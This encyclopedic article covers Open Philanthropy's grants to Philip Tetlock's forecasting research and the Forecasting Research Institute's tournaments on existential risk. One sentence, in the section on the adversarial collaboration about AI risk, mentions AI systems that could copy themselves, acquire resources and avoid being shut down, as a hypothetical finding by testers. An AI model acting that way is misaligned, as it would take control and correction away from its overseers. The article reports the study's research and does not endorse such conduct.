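# Open Philanthropy's grants to Philip Tetlock's forecasting research at the University of Pennsylvania

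## The three grants to Tetlock's group, 2016 to 2021

Between March 2016 and October 2021, the American foundation Open Philanthropy made three grants totaling $2.325 million to the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) for research led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Tetlock studies how well people predict political and economic events, and why some do it better than others. The first grant supported early work on two schemes for getting pundits and policy experts to state their predictions as numbers. The second supported a system for rewarding good reasoning in group discussion, and the third supported planning for a large contest in forecasting the distant future.

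Open Philanthropy advises donors and recommends grants for them to fund. Most of the money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and the charity evaluator GiveWell. It took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, began operating independently in 2017 and has called itself Coefficient Giving since late 2025. Other organizations often pay the grants it recommends, which makes the money harder to trace. Its *Governance* page lists the Good Ventures Foundation and donor-advised funds among the usual payers.

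### Tetlock's earlier research

Tetlock ran his first forecasting tournaments between 1984 and 2003. In a forecasting tournament, people give numerical probabilities for future events, and the organizers score them once the outcomes are known. Some 284 experts made about 28,000 predictions. They included government officials, professors and journalists, and their politics ranged from Marxist to libertarian. They often did only slightly better than chance, and they usually lost to simple algorithms that extended past trends. The experts with the biggest media profiles tended to do worse than their lesser-known colleagues. Tetlock published the study in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock on Forecasting*, Open Philanthropy's page explaining the first grant, quotes a summary in which he called the results "sobering".

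The Brier score is a common measure of the accuracy of such predictions. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's result is the average over many questions. Answering 50% every time gives a score of 0.25 regardless of the outcomes.

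Because the score squares the error, forecasters get the best expected score by stating their honest estimate. Suppose the true chance of an event is p and a forecaster states q. The expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when q equals p, so shading an estimate to sound bolder or safer makes the expected score worse. But calculating the score requires a numerical forecast and an event that everybody can later agree did or did not happen, and much public argument about policy has neither.

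According to Open Philanthropy, Tetlock's results alarmed people in the US intelligence community. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, later sponsored forecasting tournaments on geopolitical questions from 2011 to 2015. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, also a Penn psychologist, entered a team called the Good Judgment Project. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner reported in *Superforecasting* (2015), their book about the project, that the team beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, and beat rival university teams by 30% to 70%. Penn Today, the university's news service, reported that IARPA dropped all the other teams after two years.

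The team's basic method was to combine predictions from many people. It also ran randomized trials on its own forecasters and used the results to adjust the method for the following year. An hour of online training and working in teams of 12 to 15 both improved forecasts in all four seasons of the tournament. The training covered mathematical models, updating beliefs, and base rates, meaning how often a given kind of event has happened in comparable cases. Team members shared information and reasons with each other.

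The project also put its most accurate 2% of forecasters, whom it called "superforecasters", in teams together. The researchers compared them with those who had just missed the cut, ranked in the top 3% to 5%. If the superforecasters' first-year success had been luck, they should have slipped back towards the average, but they widened their lead in each of the next two years. Since the comparison group had also done very well in the first year, the widening gap suggests that working with other strong forecasters helped, beyond individual skill. The comparison cannot cleanly separate the effect of teamwork from that of skill, because the superforecasters started with the better record.

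How much superforecasters outperformed professional analysts is less certain. Open Philanthropy said they did 30% better than analysts who could read classified material, but the figure comes from a single news article whose author wrote that the forecasts were "reportedly" that much better.

### March 2016: $500,000 for forecasting in public debate

By the time the Good Judgment Project ended in mid-2015, Tetlock wanted to apply its methods to political debate. He and the writer J. Peter Scoblic explained why in the *New York Times* that October, using the debate over the Iran nuclear deal as their example. Opponents predicted that the deal would put Israel at greater risk, and supporters predicted that it would underscore American leadership. The dispute was essentially over predictions, yet hardly any of them had a date or terms clear enough to test. Tetlock expected that if pundits had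 to make explicit forecasts, the public could hold them to what their positions implied, and pundits would have a reason to listen to their opponents, who might know something that would improve the forecast.

In December 2015 Tetlock posted on Twitter about one project of this kind, the Alpha Pundit Challenge, to gauge interest. Staff at Open Philanthropy, several of whom already followed the research, contacted him about funding. They considered paying for a pilot year, a small planning meeting or a large conference that would attract attention. In the end they recommended $500,000 that Tetlock could spend on any of his forecasting work. They expected it to fund pilots of two projects, the Alpha Pundit Challenge and Adversarial Collaboration Tournaments.

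The Alpha Pundit Challenge assigned numerical probabilities to the predictions of pundits who would not give their own. *Revolutionizing the Assessment of Alpha-Pundits* (Tetlock, 2015) described the procedure. A politically balanced panel of readers takes a vague prediction from a pundit's article and uses the wording and context to estimate the range of probabilities the pundit could have meant. The organizers publish the middle of that range as the pundit's forecast and invite the pundit to correct it. Superforecasters answer the same question, and both sides wait for the outcome.

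By the time of the proposal, the team had already done this for four well-known commentators: Larry Summers, Paul Krugman, Tom Friedman and Peggy Noonan. Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, had written in the *Washington Post* that "the risks tilt heavily toward inflation rates below official targets." The panel read this as a probability between 70% and 99% and settled on 85%. The superforecasters gave 72%. If inflation stayed below target, Summers would score better, with 0.0225 against the superforecasters' 0.0784. If it did not, he would score worse, with 0.7225 against their 0.5184.

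A weakness of the method is that the winner can depend on which number the readers choose. In the same example, if the panel had settled on 70%, the bottom of its range, Summers would have scored 0.09 when inflation stayed low and lost to the superforecasters, even though his prediction was in the right direction. Phrases such as "distinct possibility" produced ranges as wide as 20% to 80%. The pundits' right of reply partly fixes this, but only if they use it. Tetlock acknowledged that a fair comparison would need many judgments from many forecasters and called the project "a long-haul effort".

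Adversarial Collaboration Tournaments required more cooperation from participants. Experts on both sides of a polarized issue, such as the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, would propose forecasting questions about it and answer them. Tetlock explained the scoring to the foundation's staff in the month of the grant, according to Open Philanthropy's notes, *A conversation with Philip Tetlock* (2016). Each side proposes questions it thinks it can predict better than its opponents, and a side wins by being more accurate on the questions the other side chose. Because the losing side wrote those questions, it is hard to dismiss the result by claiming they were slanted.

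Open Philanthropy presented the grant mainly as open-ended support for a researcher with an impressive record. Staff thought that wider use of forecasts in policy debate would very likely improve both discussion and decisions, and that funding would help Tetlock work toward this. They also applied the foundation's three criteria for choosing causes. They considered the work important because it could affect many large decisions, neglected because Tetlock did not appear to have all the funding he could use, and tractable because decades of research had already shown ways to improve forecasts.

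Staff called the grant "fairly speculative" and saw a reasonable chance that it would have little impact. Tetlock expected to have limited time for the two projects and was thinking of hiring superforecasters to run them from day to day. As far as staff knew, nobody involved had extensive experience of running a large public-facing project. The grant might also replace money that others would have given, since Tetlock had already secured $200,000 from another funder and was talking to more. Staff named the effect of Nate Silver's website FiveThirtyEight on the analysis of US presidential elections as a model of moderate success in the longer term. A very good outcome would be that people routinely check policy claims against the best available forecasts, though staff thought it very unlikely that this one grant would bring that about directly.

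They also recorded their own forecast, a 50% chance that by December 31, 2016 the Alpha Pundit Challenge, "or something like it", would have converted at least five vague predictions by pundits into numbers, beyond those in Tetlock's proposal. The team had already worked through articles by four commentators, so this was a low bar, and even odds were a cautious view of how fast the project would move. The forecast would be useful for testing the foundation's judgment only as part of a long record, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

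Staff planned to talk to Tetlock about every six months and expected to publish a written update after one or two years, or sooner if they made a follow-up grant. As of July 2025 the grant page had no update and no record of how the forecast turned out, though both may exist elsewhere. It also had no information on whether the pundit project got past its first four subjects or how Tetlock's group spent the $500,000.

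Open Philanthropy did not mention AI, a subject of its later work, when it explained this first grant. In 2016 it called the grant "a one-off grant" outside every focus area it had then defined, and only later filed it under a focus area named Forecasting. AI did come up in the March 2016 conversation, when Tetlock recommended adversarial collaboration for disputes such as when "strong AI" will arrive, but that conversation was about how the foundation could improve its own predictions.

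### July 2017: "Making Conversations Smarter, Faster"

The second grant was the largest, at two-thirds of the total. Good Ventures' *UPenn — Philip Tetlock’s Forecasting Project* page dates it to July 2017. The grant was originally $1.3 million, and Open Philanthropy added $250,000 in February 2019, bringing the recorded amount to $1.55 million. Tetlock and Mellers led the work with Daniel Kahneman, a Princeton psychologist who won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics for research on human judgment.

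Open Philanthropy's *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock’s “Making Conversations Smarter, Faster” Forecasting Project* (2017) described the project as a "collaborative reasoning system". The system would give participants in a policy debate or forecasting exercise an incentive to make contributions of high "epistemic quality", roughly those that help the group get closer to the truth. The project would also look for "super analysts", people much better than average at telling strong ideas, arguments and evidence from weak ones, just as the tournaments had found superforecasters. The grant paid for initial development and early testing, to prepare for later studies that could confirm the results.

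The parallel with superforecasters is limited. A tournament can identify good forecasters because events eventually show who was right, but events may never settle an argument about whether a policy is wise. Somebody has to judge the argument by another standard, and the judges can be wrong or partisan. The published description does not explain how the system would score a contribution or what would check the scorers.

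For the $500,000 grant, the foundation published its reasons, its doubts, a numerical forecast and a plan for follow-up. It published none of these for the second grant, which grew to three times that size, and it did not report what had come of the first. Outsiders therefore have no stated expectations to judge the second grant against, only the research it produced.

Its purpose had also shifted somewhat. The 2016 projects were about holding public figures to account, while the 2017 project was about the quality of reasoning inside a group. Kahneman's involvement fits that change. Tetlock had told the foundation's staff in March 2016 that Kahneman was particularly interested in how much organizations could improve by using group techniques to reduce noise, the random scatter in people's judgments.

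### October 2021: planning a tournament on distant events

The third grant, of $275,000, is the smallest and has the shortest explanation. According to Open Philanthropy's *University of Pennsylvania — Forecasting Tournament Planning*, it was for a detailed plan for a possible large-scale tournament, which would improve understanding of how to obtain accurate forecasts about "distant and sometimes hard-to-define events". This is the first of the three grants whose stated purpose mentions distant events, and none of the three mentions AI.

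The earlier tournaments worked because the Good Judgment Project could tell within a year or so who was accurate, and could then promote the best forecasters and change its methods. Nobody can calculate a Brier score for a forecast about the middle of the century until decades from now, when the forecast will have lost much of its use. If an event is hard to define, people may not agree even afterwards on whether it happened. A tournament on such questions needs another way to motivate careful answers and to judge whose answers to trust. That helps to explain why the foundation paid for a plan before it paid for a tournament.

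Two other grants to Penn from the same period are easy to confuse with these, but they funded separate research by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who had written questions for the Good Judgment Project. In August 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended $29,432 for Horowitz to study how the US government could use numerical forecasts in its decisions (Good Ventures, *University of Pennsylvania — Geopolitical Forecasting Research (2020)*). Horowitz completed a report, and a grant of $132,181 for further work followed in February 2021 (Good Ventures, *University of Pennsylvania — Geopolitical Forecasting Research (2021)*). Including both would raise Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants to Penn to about $2.49 million.

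### The same money in Tetlock's own funding list

None of the three grants appears under Open Philanthropy's name in the list of funding that Tetlock, in *Vita*, his curriculum vitae, gives for his career. The only entry for the foundation starts in December 2022, after the period of the Penn grants. These are the entries that bear on the forecasting work:

| Funder | Project | Dates | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
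| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | Depolarizing unnecessarily polarized debates | 2016–2019 | $1.9 million |
| IARPA | Three projects, one of them "Making Conversations Smarter Faster" | 2016–2018 | $800,000 |
| IARPA | Forecasting counterfactuals | Feb 2019–June 2022 | $6.7 million |
| Founders Pledge | Forecasting existential risks | Jan 2020–Dec 2023 | $200,000 |
| Effective Altruism Long-Term Fund | No project named | July 2021–Dec 2022 | $600,000 |
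| Musk Foundation | Tournament on existential risk | Jan 2022–Dec 2023 | $1.5 million |
| Open Philanthropy | Next generation of forecasting tournaments | Dec 2022–June 2025 | $7 million |

The first entry may well be the 2016 and 2017 grants under another name. Its title repeats almost word for word the goal that Open Philanthropy gave for the two projects of 2016, and the dates fit. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation is a charity that hosts donor-advised funds, accounts from which the donor recommends gifts and the charity legally makes them. A recipient may therefore record the charity as the funder. Open Philanthropy had such a fund there. LittleSis, a database of links between organizations, reproduces a description, apparently in the foundation's own words, which says that Open Philanthropy "typically" recommends grants to that fund. Good Ventures put $57 million into the fund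 in 2016 and $172 million in 2017, according to its tax returns on Civic Intelligence. Neither return lists a grant to Penn, although one might be expected if Good Ventures had paid Tetlock's group directly.

This is only a plausible inference. No source states that the Tetlock grants went through the fund, and the Good Ventures Foundation, a separate body, could have paid them instead. The $1.9 million figure also does not match the total for the first two grants, which was $1.8 million as originally made and $2.05 million with the 2019 addition.

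The IARPA entry matters more for judging what the grants achieved, because the intelligence agency was also paying for "Making Conversations Smarter, Faster". Research from that project may therefore have been funded by both IARPA and Open Philanthropy. Tetlock does not divide the $800,000 among the three projects it covered, so outsiders cannot work out each funder's share. IARPA also gave Tetlock's work much more money overall. It had funded the Good Judgment Project with $3.5 million to $7 million a year, while the three Open Philanthropy grants together total less than $3.5 million.

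Open Philanthropy was also not the first to pay Tetlock for forecasts of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, funded work on this from January 2020, 21 months before the planning grant. The Musk Foundation's $1.5 million in funding for a tournament on existential risk began three months after the planning grant.

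## What the Penn group found about debate and about 25-year forecasts

Several funders supported Tetlock's work at the same time, so a paper's date or topic is not enough to tell who paid for it. The best evidence is the acknowledgments, where researchers name their funders. By that evidence, the clearest product of Open Philanthropy's support is an analysis of forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 25 years. The group's studies of debate and reasoning are closer to the stated purpose of the 2016 and 2017 grants, but it is less certain that Open Philanthropy funded them.

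### Studies of debate and reasoning

Tetlock had hoped that making forecasts would draw partisans toward the middle. He tested this with Barbara Mellers and the psychologist Hal Arkes in a 2019 paper. In the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018), they argue that a tournament gives people a reason to change their minds when the facts go against them, so the two sides' views should converge.

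The two-year tournament covered domestic events in the United States. According to a summary by Good Judgment, a forecasting company that Tetlock co-founded, active participants had less polarized policy preferences than people who did not forecast, described their own politics as more moderate, and attributed more moderate views to the other side. But people willing to forecast for two years may have been less dogmatic to begin with, so forecasting may not have caused the difference. The John Templeton Foundation has funded research on whether tournaments make people more open-minded, and on whether accountability, feedback or contact with opponents' arguments is responsible.

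The aim stated in the abstract, "depolarizing unnecessarily polarized debates", is almost word for word the title of the $1.9 million project in Tetlock's funding list that may be Open Philanthropy's early grants under another name. The paper is therefore probably a product of those grants, though Tetlock could have reused the phrase in work that someone else funded.

Tetlock and Mellers also worked on *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022). The study used software to analyze forecasters' explanations of their predictions from a decade of IARPA tournaments. One tournament question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile in the summer of 2019. One forecaster wrote about what Kim Jong Un does when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of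 this kind was in 2017. The second forecaster was using a comparison class, a set of similar past cases that can supply a base rate.

An earlier version of the paper, *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, describes the method. For each of 100 questions, the researchers picked one explanation that used a comparison class and one that did not, then trained a statistical model on the words that distinguished the two types. Another program scored explanations from 1 to 7 for "dialectical complexity", roughly how far the writer engages with conflicting points of view. The researchers used only each forecaster's first explanation for each question and left out people who had answered fewer than ten questions. They then compared each person's average scores with their accuracy, after adjusting for question difficulty.

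The most accurate forecasters used more comparison classes, grappled more with opposing views and wrote more about the past. Training and teamwork, which improve accuracy, also made people's explanations more like superforecasters'. The results for individual forecasters are correlations, so writing this way may only be a sign of careful thinking. Someone who knew how the software worked could also add a "however" or mention last year's figures without thinking any harder.

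The finding is still relevant to how to judge an argument before events show whether it was right, which is the problem behind "Making Conversations Smarter, Faster", the project that received the second grant. The outcomes of the tournament questions were known, so the researchers could check which habits of reasoning were associated with accuracy. IARPA sponsored the tournaments that supplied the data. It is unclear whether Open Philanthropy helped pay for the analysis, or whether "Making Conversations Smarter, Faster" led to published results.

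### Why old long-range forecasts were hard to score

Open Philanthropy was interested in long-range forecasts because its staff made them when deciding on grants. In October 2019 Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at the foundation, published *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review of past attempts to predict events at least ten years ahead. He had hoped to learn how accurate these forecasts were, but he could learn little from most of them.

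Many of the forecasts were too vague. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Others were fairly precise but hard to check. A 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000 depended on what counted as a city, and the available sources had no figures for exactly that year.

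Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, which makes their accuracy hard to judge. Being right half the time is a good result for forecasts made with 50% confidence, but a bad one for forecasts made with 90%. There were usually no forecasts from a simple method to compare theirs with, so a good record might only mean that the questions were easy. Often nobody seems to have planned to check the forecasts, which gave forecasters little reason to try hard.

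Open Philanthropy commissioned a new study of several hundred old forecasts. The researchers scored some of them oddly because they treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. For example, a 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space stations on Earth would have in 1985. The researchers marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972.

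Muehlhauser thought Tetlock's data were among the best available. Tetlock had written that the accuracy of his experts "declined toward chance five years out", and people sometimes cited this as evidence against long-range forecasting. The decline was smaller than Muehlhauser had assumed. The experts' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by roughly 15 percentage points for forecasts one or two years ahead, and by 16 points for longer ones, mostly three to five years ahead. The forecasts explained about 16% of the variation in outcomes at short range and 13% at longer range. Tetlock had also collected some 25-year forecasts, and Muehlhauser noted that most would come due by 2022.

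### The 25-year forecasts

Tetlock's group scored two sets of long-range forecasts. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) thank Muehlhauser for his "prodding" and say that the article might never have been written without him. The MacArthur Foundation paid for the original survey in 1988, and the Mershon Center at Ohio State University paid for the one in 1997. Open Philanthropy, Founders Pledge and the Templeton Foundation supported only the analysis and writing, in 2022 and 2023. The acknowledgment doesn't specify which Open Philanthropy grant the money came from. It could have been the 2021 planning grant or the larger award that began in December 2022.

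Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated how likely each of 21 possible nuclear powers was to declare that it had nuclear weapons, backed by at least one verifiable test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for 40 possible changes to national borders through secession, force or negotiation. Participants counted as specialists if the topic was a large part of their professional work. There were four nuclear specialists in 1988, and 11 nuclear specialists and nine border specialists in 1997. The others were well-educated people from related fields.

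The researchers wanted events that were rare but not unthinkable, so they left out countries such as Iceland. Over 25 years, the event happened for five of the 42 nuclear questions (12%) and nine of the 40 border questions (23%). The table gives the Brier scores, where lower is better. The last column shows the score a forecaster would get by answering every question with the actual frequency of change. This is a demanding benchmark because nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

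| Topic | Years ahead | Share that changed | Specialists | Non-specialists | Base rate every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status | 10 | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear status | 25 | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear status | All | 8% | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
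| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Borders | All | 15% | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.13 |

Specialists were clearly more accurate than non-specialists on nuclear weapons. For countries that went nuclear within 25 years, specialists had given an average probability of 72%, against 52% from non-specialists. For countries that did not, the averages were 9% and 13%. When specialists put the chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. On borders, the difference between the groups was small and could easily have been due to chance. Errors on borders also grew about two and a half times as fast with each extra year as errors on nuclear weapons.

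The nuclear result rests on only three countries that changed status: India and Pakistan, which tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea, which did so in 2006. The total of five comes from counting Pakistan and North Korea in both surveys. In their main comparison, Tetlock and colleagues treated each country at each time horizon as a separate observation, 126 in all. But the 5-, 10- and 25-year answers about one country depend on much the same history, so the statistical tests probably make the evidence look stronger than it is.

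The paper acknowledges other weaknesses. The researchers had never made these questions a priority, and participants spent only about a minute on each country. Participants answered on an 11-point scale (0, 10%, 20% and so on) and were told to round down to zero anything closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. A forecaster who thought a country had a 4% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons gave the same answer as one who thought it impossible.

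They also grant that they picked slow-moving topics to give forecasters a fair chance, and that skeptics could dismiss the nuclear result as a lucky exception. Believers in long-range forecasting could as easily explain away the failure on borders. To address this, the paper proposes an adversarial collaboration. Each side would choose some of the questions, as in the tournaments Tetlock planned in 2016, and would also say in advance how much a given result should change its mind. Suppose skeptics see a 10% chance that specialists will have a sizable advantage beyond 25 years, and optimists see a 50% chance. Finding such an advantage would then shift the odds between the two views by a factor of five toward the optimists.

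### How risk adds up over time

Long-range forecasts also test whether people understand how a small yearly risk accumulates. If an event has probability f in each period and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is 1 − (1 − f)^T. With a risk of 1% a year, the chance that the event doesn't happen in 100 years is 0.99^100, or about 0.366, so the chance that it happens at least once in the century is 63.4%.

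One common mistake is to add up the yearly risks, which gives 100% for the century and makes a likely event look certain. Another is to average them, which gives 1% and makes it look very unlikely. Participants avoided the crudest errors, and their probabilities generally rose with time. Their 10- and 25-year answers differed from the formula's results by an average of 8 percentage points, compared with 10 for simple addition. Those who gave a five-year risk of 10% or more tended to raise it too little for the longer periods.

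Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear specialists were more accurate partly because they followed the formula more closely. The evidence for this is weak, since expertise did not significantly predict how close people came to the formula. The coarse scale also makes this hard to test. A risk of 1% a year comes to 4.9% over five years and 22% over 25. Someone who followed the instructions would have answered zero for five years and 20% for 25, which looks inconsistent even though the reasoning is sound.

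### Commentaries and reply

The journal published three commentaries by political scientists, who accepted that specialists had done better on nuclear weapons and tried to explain why the advantage did not carry over to borders. Poast, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, attributed the difference to technical knowledge. People who follow the news tend to underestimate how hard it is to build a nuclear weapon, but they can understand a border dispute fairly well. Treisman (2024), in *What is predictable?*, proposed more generally that expertise helps when events follow regular causes that are not obvious to everyone. Solingen (2024), in *Nuclear cascades or more of the same?*, suggested that non-specialists had assumed that any threatened country able to build a bomb would do so, and had overlooked domestic politics and sanctions.

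*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, the reply by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), gives a breakdown by country that partly supports Solingen. It covers eight countries that had a motive to build a nuclear bomb but did not. Non-specialists gave higher probabilities than specialists for six, including Saudi Arabia (14% against 6%) and Japan (10% against 5%). The specialists' worst miss was Iran, which they gave a 52% chance. Tetlock and his colleagues had already found that the specialists kept their lead if Iran was counted as a nuclear power. In the reply they warned that the lead would disappear quickly if an Iranian bomb had led many other countries to build their own.

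The reply also measured how well forecasters ranked cases. The score is the chance that a case that came true had received a higher probability than one that did not, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On nuclear weapons, specialists scored 0.98 at five years and 0.97 at 25, while non-specialists' scores fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, both groups' scores fell from about 0.86 to 0.75.

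As an example of practical use, the paper reports that a government acting whenever specialists gave a five-year risk of 30% would have caught 82% of cases, with a false-alarm rate of 4%. But only one change fell within any five-year window, Pakistan's in 1998, and 11 specialists had given forecasts for it, so the 82% appears to mean that nine of those 11 were right about one country.

Poast also questioned whether yes-or-no predictions are the right thing to test. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to major war, assuming that NATO would dissolve. NATO expanded instead, but many people still count the prediction as a failure. Tetlock and colleagues largely agreed. They said a government would learn more from estimates of how sanctions or threats would change the chance of an Iranian bomb than from the overall probability, but conceded that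 forecasting research was still far from providing such estimates.

### Forecasts of nuclear war

All the nuclear and border questions concerned things that had happened before, and some of them happened again. That gave forecasters past cases to learn from and gave researchers successes to count. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, which nobody has done since 1945. These were the average answers:

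| Years ahead | Nuclear specialists | Non-specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 13% |
| 25 | 11% | 18% |
| 50 | 29% | 30% |
| 100 | 40% | 42% |

Specialists scored better over the first 25 years, but only because they gave lower probabilities of nuclear war and none occurred. Someone who answered zero would have beaten them. If nuclear war had broken out by 2007, specialists would have scored 0.85, worse than the non-specialists' 0.73. Even if the true risk had been 5% a year, the chance of 25 years without nuclear war would have been about 28%, so its absence since 1997 is only modest evidence that the risk was low.

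Tetlock and colleagues recommend a different score for catastrophes, the negative logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. If a disaster occurs, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.98, and one who gave it 10% gets 0.81. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 2.3, so the relative penalty for dismissing the risk is much larger. The logarithmic score gives forecasters more reason to take small risks seriously, but it cannot show who was right about an event that has not happened.

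The specialists' forecasts are consistent with each other, since a risk of 5% per decade compounds to the 40% they gave for a century. The non-specialists' 13% per decade would compound to 75%, far above the 42% they gave. Part of that gap may come from averaging. When members of a group disagree, their average forecast for a century is lower than the figure compounded from their average forecast for a decade, even if each member compounds correctly. Consistent forecasts can still all be too high or too low. The two groups also gave almost the same forecasts for 50 and 100 years, so knowing which group had been more accurate until 2022 does little to narrow the estimate for the rest of the century.

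## The Forecasting Research Institute and its forecasts of AI risk

Tetlock's research on long-range forecasting soon moved to a new non-profit, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), where he is chief scientist and has chaired the board since 2022. FRI had already run a big tournament on existential risk when Open Philanthropy made its first large award to the institute in December 2022. The tournament was close to what the 2021 grant paid Tetlock to plan, and Open Philanthropy described the new award as a follow-up to that grant.

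| Purpose | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Science of forecasting (two grants over three years) | December 2022 | $6,305,675 |
| Project on disagreement about AI risk | March 2023 | $150,000 |
| Prize for the report on the 2022 tournament | After July 2023 | $75,000 |
| Analysis of past forecasting competitions | — | $60,000 |
| Benchmark for AI forecasting | — | $100,000 |
| Panel of AI experts (over two years) | — | $1,071,000 |
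| General support (two grants over three years) | February 2025 | $10,080,000 |

The awards total about $17.8 million, more than seven times what Tetlock's group at Penn received. The first two dates come from Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* and *Forecasting Research Institute — AI Forecasting Project*. Tetlock's funding list includes $7 million from Open Philanthropy starting in the same month as the first award. This is probably the same grant, although the amounts differ.

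About 92% of the money came in the two largest awards, which supported FRI's research in general, so outsiders often can't tell which studies the money paid for. According to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support*, the 2025 funding is for work on methods of forecasting existential risk, estimates of such risks, and early warning signs. This funding should outlast the foundation's Forecasting Fund, which Coefficient Giving began winding down in February 2026.

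### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

FRI's tournament ran from June through October 2022. It had 169 participants, 80 of them experts and 89 superforecasters by FRI's later count. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, an early account, gives 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. The participants answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, some to be resolved within a few years and others not until 2100.

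Tetlock lists $1.5 million from the Musk Foundation as the funding for the tournament itself. Open Philanthropy gave FRI the $75,000 prize only after the report came out in July 2023, though its December 2022 award may have paid for some of the analysis.

Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters. FRI then merged these into mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read a summary of another team's best arguments and could revise its forecasts again. FRI rewarded participants for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

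FRI could score forecasts on short-range questions by waiting for the outcome. For the rest it used reciprocal scoring, in which each participant predicts the median forecast of other skilled forecasters. The organizers can score that prediction as soon as everyone has submitted a forecast. If a participant thinks the others are well informed and trying hard, the best way to predict their median is to think carefully about the true probability. This gives participants a reason to work on questions that may not be resolved in their lifetimes.

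The drawback is that the method rewards agreement with the group, even if the group is wrong. Suppose a participant thinks a disaster has a 10% chance but expects the others' median to be 1%. With a squared-error score, answering 10% brings an expected penalty of (0.10 − 0.01)² = 0.0081, and answering 1% brings none. A participant who knows something important that the others don't will score best by ignoring it, unless the others are persuaded. The tournament also asked participants separately for their own beliefs.

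The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reported these median beliefs about AI. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| AI causes, by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe | 12% | 2.1% |
| Human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap between participants' forecasts. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, and colleagues published the results in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2025. They found that the participants most worried about AI also overestimated how worried the others were.

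### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

FRI used the $150,000 from Open Philanthropy to hold a more intensive debate in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, and asked them to work out why they disagreed. The concerned group were AI experts recommended by Open Philanthropy's staff and others in the effective altruism movement, according to FRI's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. Neither group was a representative sample, and the funder helped to choose one of them.

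At the start, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 25%, and the skeptics' was 0.10%. After eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Many participants said their forecasts had changed for reasons other than the arguments they had heard. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain why the skeptics' forecasts changed so little.

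Much of the disagreement came from different starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes extinction within a few decades unlikely. The concerned group gave more weight to cases where a more capable species had wiped out less capable ones. When FRI asked about the next thousand years and included less extreme harms, such as a large fall in population or very low well-being, the medians were much closer, at 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group. This suggests that the two groups disagreed mostly about how fast and how severe the harm would be. The skeptics didn't necessarily expect extinction to come later, because the less extreme harms could occur without it.

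The groups also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was a finding by independent testers that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected that learning whether this had happened would bring their estimates somewhat closer together. Josh Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the study in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

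### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

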